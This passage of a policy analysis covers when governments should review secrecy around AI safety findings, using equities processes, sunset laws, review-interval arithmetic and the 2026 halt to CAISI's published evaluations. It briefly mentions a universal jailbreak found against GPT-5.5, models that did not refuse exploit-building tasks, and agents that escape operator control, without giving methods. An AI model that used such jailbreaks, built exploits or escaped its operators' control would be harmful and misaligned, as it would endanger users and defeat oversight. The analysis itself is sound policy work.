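| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Each flaw the government keeps | Yearly; one business day after known exploitation | Equities Review Board | Risk to users, intelligence value, commerce, foreign relations | The flaw stays secret |
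| UK Equities Process | Each flaw GCHQ keeps | Within 12 months; sooner on new evidence | Equity Board, then senior officials | Possible fixes, intelligence value, risk to the UK and allies | The flaw stays secret |
| Canada's framework | Each flaw CSE keeps | At least every 12 months; sooner on significant new information | Equities Review Board, then senior officials | Adversaries' abilities, damage, mitigation, intelligence value | The flaw stays secret |
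| Executive Order 13526: documents | Each classified record | Date or event; normally 10 years, up to 25 | The classifying official | Expected damage to national security | Declassification, at least on paper |
| Executive Order 13526: guides | Instructions for classifying | At least every 5 years | Agency heads | Whether the guidance fits current circumstances | The old guide stays in use |
| H5N1 papers | Advice on two papers | None set; reversed after 101 days | Advisory board, government, journals | Danger, public health benefit, feasibility of restricted sharing | Journals may publish |
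| US computer export limits | Speed above which exports need a licence | Every 6 months from 1999 | The president, with reports to Congress | Availability of similar machines, military uses | The old limit covers more and more ordinary machines |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | High-risk uses, prohibited practices; later the whole Act | Yearly; larger reviews every 4 years | The Commission reports; amendments mostly need EU legislators | Technical progress, effects on safety and rights | The Act stays as it is |
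| California's SB 53 | Definitions of models and developers | Yearly from 2027 | Department of Technology recommends; legislature decides | Technical developments, scientific literature, standards | The definitions stay as they are |

Outsiders can more easily tell whether a review took place when the rule requires someone to publish the result. The US classification review had a fixed deadline and public reports, so outsiders could count the retired guides. For the equities processes, they know that ten decisions were changed in one US fiscal year, but they have no comparable count for Britain or Canada. They can't tell how thorough the other yearly reviews were.

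The strongest evidence for change comes from cases in which a theft, a dispute among scientists or pressure from computer makers forced officials to reconsider. Scheduled reviews can still be useful. Nothing in the public record ties the ten American reconsiderations to such an event, and nobody would have retired hundreds of old classification guides because of a single incident. Most of the public cases ended in disclosure or looser rules, but a review that kept a dangerous secret safe would leave little trace. These cases therefore can't show that frequent reviews should usually lead to openness.

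### How closely AI safety information resembles these cases

Software flaws are the nearest match for the weaknesses that AI testers find, because in both cases it matters whether others will find the flaw and whether it can be fixed. But the equities processes weigh disclosure against the value of using a flaw, whereas a testing body like AISI usually restricts a finding to prevent misuse or protect a developer's secrets. A testing body that shares flaws with spy agencies takes on the same conflict of interest. SecurityWeek notes that the American and British processes each exempt flaws that came from the other country. AI findings held jointly by the two governments could escape review in a similar way unless they agree which government is responsible.

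Weapons secrets resemble detailed instructions for biological or chemical attacks, because many of the dangers can't be patched. They can stay useful to an adversary for decades, since building the weapon also takes materials and skilled people. US nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act, which keeps it secret until officials declassify it. This default makes sense when r is close to zero and a mistake is irreversible. It would be a bad one for scores on hacking tests, which go out of date quickly.

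Like a mixed AI test report, the H5N1 papers contain details that help both surveillance teams and attackers. But university scientists had written the papers and wanted to publish them, so the government had to defend secrecy in public, where outside experts could dispute its reasons. When a government restricts its own test report, outsiders may not know that the report exists. They would then lack the facts to demand a second look like the one the H5N1 papers received after three months, so a review would depend on the government having scheduled one itself.

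## How to choose the interval between reviews

Most scheduled reviews in existing secrecy regimes take place every year or every five years. AI may need a shorter interval, and a government can estimate one from how fast conditions change, what a review costs and how much harm an outdated rule does.

### Drift between reviews

Recent estimates of the doubling time of AI capabilities range from about four months to about eight. Over T months, a capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d).

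| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 5 years | About 33,000-fold | About 180-fold |

The last row is simple arithmetic, not a forecast, since the trend may change long before five years are up. Still, it shows that an official who sets a five-year interval is making a decision about models he can't picture.

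Risk doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as a measure of capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 16 minutes. A 33,000-fold increase would bring that to about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. If breaking into a certain hospital takes a skilled attacker ten hours, the hospital's risk jumps when models can complete ten-hour tasks, but earlier and later doublings may make little difference. Some dangers also depend on things a model doesn't supply, such as skill with laboratory equipment, and defenders can use the same models. The doubling time therefore helps an official judge how soon to recheck an assumption, but not how much harm to expect.

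### Balancing the cost of reviews against the cost of delay

Suppose that a review costs c, including the time of outside experts, and that the rule fits conditions when the review ends. The monthly loss from the ageing rule then grows by g each month. After T months it has reached gT, so it averages gT/2 over the period. Reviews every T months cost c/T a month. The average monthly cost is therefore

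c/T + gT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2c/g). Businesses use the same arithmetic to decide how often to reorder stock.

With the illustrative values c = 50 and g = 4, in any common unit, the best interval is 5 months. If g doubles to 8, the interval falls only to 3.5 months, because of the square root. The table shows the monthly cost of other intervals when g = 4.

| Interval | Cost of reviews | Cost of an outdated rule | Total |
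|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 months | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 months | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 year | 4.2 | 24 | 28.2 |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 120 | 120.8 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of c and g are enough. A five-year interval costs six times the minimum.

Officials can estimate g from their own reviews, since they can't look it up. Whenever they change a rule, they can record when the change first became justified and roughly how much harm the delay caused. After a few reviews, they will have a range for g.

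The loss might also accelerate. If g starts at 4 and doubles every 4 months, the best interval is about 4 months, and yearly reviews cost 2.6 times the minimum instead of 1.4 times.

Slow reviews cause a separate loss. If a review takes two months to change anything, the new rule is already two months old when it takes effect, which adds 2g, or 8 units a month, to the loss regardless of the interval between reviews. The government would save about as much by switching from yearly reviews to five-monthly ones. An agency that can't review more often may therefore gain just as much by finishing its reviews faster.

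### Dating the review of a single item

For one withheld document, an official can estimate how long its secrecy is likely to last. Let h be the number of months in which the chance that adversaries still lack the information halves. If they lack it at the start, then after t months

k = 1 − 2^(−t/h).

In the earlier example, restricted sharing became better than withholding at k = 0.13, and publication became better than restricted sharing at k = 0.81. The table shows when k crosses those thresholds, calculated from their unrounded values. The thresholds and the values of h are illustrative.

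| h | Restricted sharing becomes best | Publication becomes best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | After 0.8 months | After 9.7 months |
| 12 months | After 2.4 months | After 29 months |
| 142 months | After 29 months | After 29 years |

The last row corresponds to the rate in Ablon and Bogart's study, where outsiders rediscovered 5.7% of software flaws each year. The study predates AI models that can search for flaws, so a government that still relied on that rate might keep a flaw secret for decades when it should have planned for a period of months.

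For a finding about what a released model can do, the lag of open-weight models is a better starting point for h than the doubling time of AI capabilities. Using the doubling time as h would be a mistake because models could double in ability every four months without making it any easier to guess which questions are in a government's private test.

When h is 4 months, the first threshold comes after about three and a half weeks, sooner than many committees could meet again. If any recipient can reduce the danger, the official may as well start with restricted sharing, which in the example adds at most 6 units to an expected loss that could reach 100.

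The second threshold depends on how much the public would gain from publication. If the other public benefits are worth 10 units, publication becomes the best option at k = 0.63, which k reaches after 5.7 months if h = 4 and after 17 months if h = 12.

Officials will rarely know h precisely. If they think it lies between 4 and 12 months, and they count no other public benefits, the time for publication falls between 10 and 29 months. They should set the first review for about month nine, because a review held too early only takes some staff time.

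What reviewers find should change the date of the next review. Suppose h is 4 months and they test open-weight models after 4 months, when k has reached 0.5. If adversaries have the information, the test shows it 70% of the time, and it never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, k falls to 0.23, and publication becomes the best option after another 8.2 months instead of 5.7. That justifies a later review, but not as late as if k had fallen to zero.

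The formula assumes that k rises smoothly, but one new open-weight model can raise it suddenly. A policy with a review date calculated this way also needs a trigger for an earlier review.

### Calendars, triggers, sunsets and item dates

| Design | What it does well | How it fails | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Catches changes that nobody thought to track | Reacts late to a sudden change | The old rule stays |
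| Trigger | Reacts quickly to an expected change | Misses unexpected changes; needs someone to read the indicator | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | Forces a decision | Can remove a useful rule because of an unrelated dispute | The rule ends |
| Review date on each withheld item | Fits the interval to the information | Takes many small decisions; can miss the combined risk of many secrets | Depends on the default that officials attach to the date |

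Scheduled reviews and triggers work better together than either does alone. If reviews are yearly and changes can happen at any time, a change waits six months on average to be reviewed. If a trigger catches 80% of changes after one month and the yearly review catches the rest, the average wait falls to about two months. Without the trigger, reviews would have to happen every four months to match that.

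Sunset clauses are harder to judge. The legal scholar Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue if legislators do nothing, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing a law takes so much effort. The Mercatus Center (2015) reports that sunset periods in US states typically run from four to twelve years, and that legislative staff or state auditors usually review the law before it expires.

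Supporters of sunset clauses expect the deadline to produce better decisions. The publisher's summary of *Law and the Limits of Government*, a book on temporary legislation, lists as one benefit that lobbies reveal more information when a law has to be renewed. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that sunsets don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that lawmakers probably can't work out the right length for one. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that state sunsets seem to bring gains when the threat of expiry is credible and well designed, but that finding is about state agencies and regulations. Businesses save money when an unnecessary licensing rule expires, whereas the effect of letting a rule about dangerous information expire depends on whether the rule protected secrecy or the people who share the information.

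### The 2015 Act and its three extensions

When companies share information about cyber threats, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from antitrust law, public records requests, and some lawsuits. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, partly so that lawmakers would have to revisit its effects on civil liberties and update it as technology changed.

Congress has twice missed the deadline to renew the government's cyber information-sharing law. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives the dates of both lapses, based on official guidance.

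| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

At the start of December 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire within days. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a government funding package that might also include the defence bill. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026)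 reported that negotiations were continuing and no text had been published, so the ten-year extension was far from certain.

The lapses did less visible damage than many people had feared. About a month into the first one, Nick Andersen of CISA said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025), though he still wanted a ten-year renewal. But CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) cites the security chief of a health-sector sharing group, who saw companies become less willing to share threat information with the government and agencies send less back. The shutdown may partly explain why agencies sent less, since many federal staff were not at work. Neither person gave figures for how much companies had shared before and during the lapse.

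There is better evidence for the harms of uncertainty. According to CNAS, industry members, including a senior director at the Business Software Alliance, reported involving lawyers more before they shared threat intelligence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to re-examine their sharing relationships immediately and prepare for another lapse. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Michael Daniel, who now leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, saw little change among existing participants. But he thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and that the dispute had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. Neither effect would show up in a count of how much information organisations currently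 share.

Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date. If so, companies that shared information during the lapses may have been protected, but they had to decide whether to share before they knew that.

The sunset hasn't yet brought the reform it was meant to encourage. The Act doesn't specifically address AI, and the February extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). The House bill would add a definition of AI, so the deadline may have helped to produce a draft. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Someone who shares his concern could reply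 that a sunset exists to give a minority this kind of leverage. However, using that leverage can leave hospitals and banks without a protection that most of Congress supports.

The dispute also directly affects AI safety information. In July, industry groups wrote that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

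Lawmakers can make a lapse less harmful by letting existing arrangements continue after a law expires. Section 702, a US law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, expired in June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) explains that existing court orders let agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027, which gives Congress a second deadline. The director of national intelligence testified that the volume collected had not fallen substantially.

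### Publication can't be undone

A government can't recall a document after publishing it, so it has a reason to keep the document restricted while it waits for better evidence, even when publication already looks slightly better.

Suppose that the other public benefits are worth 10 units, so publication has an expected loss of 40. Officials think there is a 60% chance that k is 0.9 and a 40% chance that it is 0.3. Restricted sharing leads to a loss of 54.6 in the first case and 22.2 in the second, or 41.6 on average, so publishing today has the lower expected loss by 1.6 units. If an accurate test could settle which value is right, officials could restrict sharing until the result came in and then publish only if k was 0.9. Their expected loss would be 32.9, which is 7.1 units less than if they published today, before counting any loss from the delay. If each month of delay adds 2 units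 of loss, they should wait for a test that takes three months but not for one that takes four.

The calculation justifies waiting only if someone is running a test. "We might learn something later" could otherwise justify secrecy forever.

Some losses from secrecy can't be undone either. A warning in April doesn't help a hospital that criminals attacked in March. Decisions that voters make without the facts are also hard to reverse. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) describes how the US Defense Department in 2017 classified its counts of troops overseas, which it had routinely published. Figures released after a lawsuit showed that the administration had not reduced troop levels in Iraq until the very end of the president's term, despite promises to do so. Hathaway also argues that excessive secrecy harms security by hindering coordination within government and leading to bad decisions.

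The losses from publishing too early and from withholding information usually build up at different speeds. Publishing a tested method for making a pathogen too early could do most of its damage through a single misuse, whereas the losses from withholding a hacking score grow a little each month as defenders plan around old assumptions. This is a reason for a cautious default in biology and a short deadline in cybersecurity.

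Secrets may also become public without the government's consent, and Swire argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that governments must plan for this. If officials write a public version of a document when they first restrict it, they can release that version quickly after a leak, with advice for defenders.

### Uncertainty, lobbying and fatigue

Frequent reviews have drawbacks that c may not include. A developer that lends a government an unreleased model wants to know how the government will treat the findings, and it may be less willing to cooperate if the rules can change every few months. The history of the 2015 Act only partly supports this worry. Companies called their lawyers because a legal protection had ended or might soon end. A review that leaves the rule in force until officials decide otherwise is much less threatening. The government can also give 30 days' notice of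 ordinary changes and keep any promises it made when it received the material.

Each review is also an opportunity for lobbying. A developer whose safeguards failed a test has a strong reason to argue for secrecy, while each of the thousands of customers who would benefit from the result has only a weak reason to argue for disclosure. Reviewing less often wouldn't solve this, because a company that won once would keep its advantage for longer. It would help if officials made everyone address the same estimates, such as how many customers have installed a fix, and published a list of who took part. Lobbyists sometimes know things that officials don't, and officials can check evidence on a specific question more easily than a general plea for confidentiality.

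Fatigue is the most serious of these problems. US agencies have 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request, but Hathaway notes that the wait is often months and sometimes years. A short deadline achieves little if staff don't have time to meet it, and tired reviewers may renew everything.

A government can reduce the work by sorting its documents according to how quickly they age. If it has 200 restricted documents and each takes half a day to review, reviewing them all quarterly takes 400 staff-days a year. If only 50 age quickly, it can review those quarterly and the other 150 yearly, which takes 175 staff-days. It can also start each review with a short check of whether any estimate has changed, and hold a full review only if one has. Cutting the average cost of a review from 50 to 12.5 halves the best interval in the earlier formula to 2.5 months.

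What happens to a record by default if no one reviews it also affects the workload. The US rule that old records become public after 25 years gained so many exemptions that a former head of the office overseeing classification called the result "enforced systematic review". Hathaway proposes a ten-year limit on secrecy, except for nuclear weapons information and the identities of living informants. An agency that wanted to keep anything else secret for longer would have to ask an independent board. She expects agencies to provide enough reviewers once unreviewed records are released by default. That is plausible, but the backlog that followed the 25-year rule shows that agencies may ask for exemptions first. Ten years would also be far too long for most findings about AI.

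### A combined schedule

The schedule below gives each kind of information a calendar date, a trigger and a default. Only the policy as a whole has a sunset.

| Subject | Scheduled review | What brings it forward | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General result on a released model's hacking ability | Every 3 months | An open-weight model matches the result | The government publishes it after 6 months |
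| Unfixed flaw in a product | Every month | The maker releases a patch, or attackers use the flaw | It stays restricted, and the agency's head must explain why |
| Method for drawing out abilities or defeating safeguards | Every 6 months | A much stronger model or a better safeguard appears | It stays restricted, and an independent auditor is told |
| Tested biological or chemical method | Every year | A countermeasure appears, or adversaries seem to have the method | It stays restricted, and an independent auditor is told |
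| Rules for sorting findings into these groups | Every 6 months | Several items in one group turn out to be in the wrong place | The old rules stay |
| The disclosure policy, including these intervals | Every 2 years, with a sunset | A major incident or a new law | Existing restrictions continue, but each new one needs a minister's approval |

The sunset in the last row is meant to be inconvenient enough that officials want to avoid it, without releasing anything dangerous or removing protection from those who share information. The auditor would also review all restricted items together once a year, because reviewing them on separate dates can miss the risk that one theft would release everything.

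The arithmetic supports only some of these choices. It favours shorter intervals for information that ages quickly and a scheduled review to back up every trigger, and it suggests that an interval wrong by a factor of two does limited harm. The six-month limit for hacking results is close to the 5.7 months calculated above, but that figure depends on an assumed h of 4 months and on assumed public benefits. The other intervals are judgements, and the two-year sunset has the least evidence. The defaults also reflect a choice of values. Publishing hacking results by default allows some extra misuse in order to keep defenders better informed, while restricting biological methods by default means some will stay secret for longer than necessary.

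## The 2026 halt to published US model evaluations

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. No public document announces the instruction, explains it or sets an end date. Information about it comes from an executive order, a few assessments, some heavily redacted records and the accounts of unnamed officials.

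### What CAISI published before June

The centre's best-known evaluations were of Chinese models, with American models included mostly for comparison. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about their censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November. On 1 May 2026 the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last one before the order.

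Because the centre published its findings, outsiders could dispute them. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro described a widening gap between American and Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index that showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that the centre had a political agenda.

By then the centre was already losing control of its affairs. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the announcement taken down while they finished an executive order. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation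 Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) was still describing the agreements on 5 June.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order on 2 June. Its official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is about defending computer networks, and one clause created the clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle. Section 3 is about testing models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

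1. Develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

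The NSA's director determines what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and others. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no criteria for what is appropriate and has no provision on sharing assessments with the public. It sets deadlines for starting work but no date for reviewing the arrangement, and it doesn't expire.

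It is also unclear who decides what to share. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) read the order as giving the NSA's director that power. But the sentence about the director covers "such a determination", which more naturally means setting the threshold or deciding whether a model crosses it. The order gives the agencies joint responsibility for sharing, so it doesn't settle what happens if the NSA wants to withhold an assessment and CISA wants to release it.

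The classified process covers only cyber capabilities. Section 3 does not classify findings about biology, chemistry or censorship, and the order does not name CAISI or require it to stop publishing.

### The reported instruction and the July assessments

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources in a story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her quoted statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. CAISI went on testing models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* later cited two sources who said the same.

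If officials did stop all assessments in June, the complete halt lasted about six weeks, because CAISI published two in July. The first covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its cover is dated 8 July, but the document gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI can't have released this version before then. The second, a joint assessment with UK AISI, covered Kimi K3 and was released on 23 July and updated on 12 August.

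The centre seems to have published no later model evaluation by the start of December. On 24 November, its official page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) went further on 8 November and said the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, since the centre was still publishing guidance and working on test methods.

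| Date in 2026 | Publication | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| July | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | Yes, with named American models for comparison |
| 23 July | Joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3 | Yes, but the American models are unnamed |
| October | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed by Scale AI with the centre | Scale's own results for about 30 models |
| 16 October | Guidance on AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | No |
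| 24 November | Draft on measuring how much AI helps a user, for public comment | No |

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the October guidance, which sets out ten practices for handling agents that escape their operators' control. The November draft is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Scale, not the government, published DualChem and, according to FedScoop, held back the test data.

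The July assessments were narrower than earlier ones. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment names the American models it scores on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits for Chrome flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 assessment gives only averages for the leading American models. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that those unnamed models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Neither government explained why it left out the names. The developers might have asked for the omission, and it may have had nothing to do with the June instruction.

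The results also no longer cover censorship. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but not whether the model repeats Chinese government positions, even though the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to test for this and publish the findings "as appropriate".

The lack of published evaluations after July may be partly due to a staff shortage. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned that month, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Without a written instruction, outsiders can't tell whether officials are forbidding the centre to publish or it has too few people to finish a report.

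### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August, the last day the order allowed. It showed the framework to selected technology companies but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release. The preview had mostly excluded smaller and open-source developers, and the organisations argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest companies while everyone else had to work without seeing the framework.

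Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost nothing in them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel said then that she expected an agreement "very soon" on a schedule for further records.

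Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order states that Section 3 authorises no compulsory licensing, but the government has other ways to pressure developers. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer that has seen this might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Outsiders can't check how much choice developers have, because the relevant text is secret.

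There is a reasonable argument for keeping the framework's exact threshold and test tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But the large companies that received the preview are the ones best able to do that. The argument also doesn't extend to the framework's legal basis, the list of participants or the steps of a review, since an adversary would gain little from knowing them. Allen describes the framework as covering models whose developers keep their code private, which could explain why open-source companies were left out of the preview. Those companies can't confirm this without seeing the rules.

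### The centre's position in late 2026

On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "unclassified evaluations" among the centre's tasks but doesn't commit the centre to publishing them.

The Associated Press, citing only unnamed sources, reported that the centre has an informal link to the White House. The reported link worries critics, but others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The October guidance shows that the centre can produce public work with the NSA, as Senator Budd had urged, though advice on containing agents reveals less about any one company than a test result does.

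### The arguments on each side

Officials have not publicly explained the halt, so the case for it rests on the order and the events of that spring. In April, Mythos Preview far exceeded the previous trend in cyber capability. The order cites new national security concerns arising from such advances and aims to protect American technology from theft. A detailed government report could show a foreign intelligence service which model is most worth stealing, and show criminals which abilities to look for while most organisations are still weeks behind on repairs. If the agencies planned to use some of CAISI's tests in the classified process, each new score might also reveal something about the threshold. Since publication can't be undone, a 60-day pause while officials settled the rules would have been a precaution with few drawbacks.

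According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations, and others were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The halt may have been motivated by both a desire for control and concern about the danger. A written justification would have made it easier to tell whether the scope of the halt matched the danger.

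Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June. He argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked only that officials allow publication "to the extent possible". This modest request is hard to oppose because it would still let officials withhold dangerous details.

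Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was more concerned about propaganda. In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he told the Commerce Secretary that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind and that the centre had stopped publishing findings on how those models manipulate content. He asked for answers by 1 September. Khanna concluded that the government risked being unable to assess these models, but that doesn't follow from a halt to publication alone, because the centre could still run the tests and brief officials privately. His argument is stronger for businesses and members of the public, who also choose which models to use and wouldn't receive those briefings.

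Developers defended CAISI, though not necessarily its right to publish. In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and it had discussed the centre's importance with administration officials. A company may defend the centre because it prefers testing by civilian specialists to testing by security agencies that might delay its releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment.

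The way officials used, or didn't use, the centre's work strengthened the accountability argument. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision and attributed it to a struggle among the president's advisers. If CAISI had published even a summary, outsiders could have asked whether its findings supported the export controls. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions "in the public eye".

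### What the UK published meanwhile

AISI kept publishing throughout the year, and it named American models. It reported on Mythos Preview in April, published its comparison of open-weight and closed models in July, and reported on GPT-6 Astra in December.

AISI's April report on GPT-5.5 shows how much a testing body can publish without revealing an attack method. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) summarizes what the report disclosed. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model AISI had tested on individual cyber tasks, and AISI's experts had needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI had been unable to verify the final version. A customer could use that information to decide how much to trust OpenAI's safeguards. An attacker would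 learn that a jailbreak had existed, but not how to carry it out.

| | United States after June | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Models assessed in public | Two Chinese models | American and Chinese models |
| Are American models named? | In one assessment of two | Yes |
| Typical detail | Benchmark scores, error margins, test settings | Success rates, attempts, costs, limits of the test |
| Safeguard failures | Described for the Chinese models | Described for American models too |

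Apart from any difference in secrecy, AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, and Transformer estimated in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses, or the developers may not have been free to mention its findings.

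No one appears to have identified an attack that relied on a published result from either centre. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because attackers have no reason to name their sources and investigators rarely learn what they read. There is also no evidence that the American halt prevented an attack. The benefits of publication are easier to see but still modest. Publication let outsiders dispute CAISI's account of the gap with China, and it let readers learn that nobody independent had verified OpenAI's repair. The repair itself was not a benefit of publication, since AISI could have prompted it by telling OpenAI privately. Budd gave no figures for how many businesses had avoided unsafe models because of CAISI's reports.

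The American halt also protected less information because Britain published its own evaluations. Once AISI had reported how well an American model attacks a network, an adversary could read that result, so withholding a similar US evaluation hid very little. In September, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. This could keep AISI from publishing such results, although it did not prevent the December results.

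### Which conditions had changed

Model capability had clearly changed by June, which raised D, the possible harm, for information about cyberattacks. Defenders had not become faster to match, so giving operators and software makers early access to results had become more valuable. Adversaries' capabilities were changing too, but this strengthened the case for openness for many findings, because open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 were only months behind closed ones.

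These changes support different choices for different kinds of information.

| Information | What had changed by summer 2026 | Choice that the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of a Chinese open-weight model | Anyone could download it and run similar tests | Publish |
| General hacking scores of a released American model | The danger had grown, but open-weight models followed within months | Publish, after a short delay if operators need a warning first |
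| Hacking results for an unreleased American model | The danger had grown, and few adversaries could test the model | Restrict until release |
| Jailbreaks and methods for drawing out abilities | Some become more useful with stronger models | Restrict |
| Tested biological or chemical methods | The order does not address them | Restrict, as before |
| Findings on censorship and propaganda | Nothing relevant to cyberattacks | Publish |
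| Procedure and legal basis of the review framework | New in August | Publish, but keep the test tasks secret |

Halting every kind of assessment was therefore too broad, even if officials were right about the cyber danger. Their practice in July was closer to the table, since they released capability results for two Chinese models. But those releases also expose a weakness in the argument from misuse. The GLM-5.2 assessment disclosed that the model never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, and the Kimi K3 assessment disclosed that that model's safeguards hadn't prevented such work either. A criminal could use both facts to choose a model, but publishing them was still defensible because anyone could discover them by trying the models. The same reasoning would have allowed officials to publish general results about released American models, so the difference in treatment may partly reflect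 a wish to protect American companies.

The omission of the censorship findings is the hardest to justify. Reporting that a chatbot avoids certain political subjects doesn't help anyone break into a network, and it gives a restricted group nothing to repair. If officials had another reason for leaving the findings out, such as diplomacy with China, they did not give it.

### What a trigger and a review date would have altered

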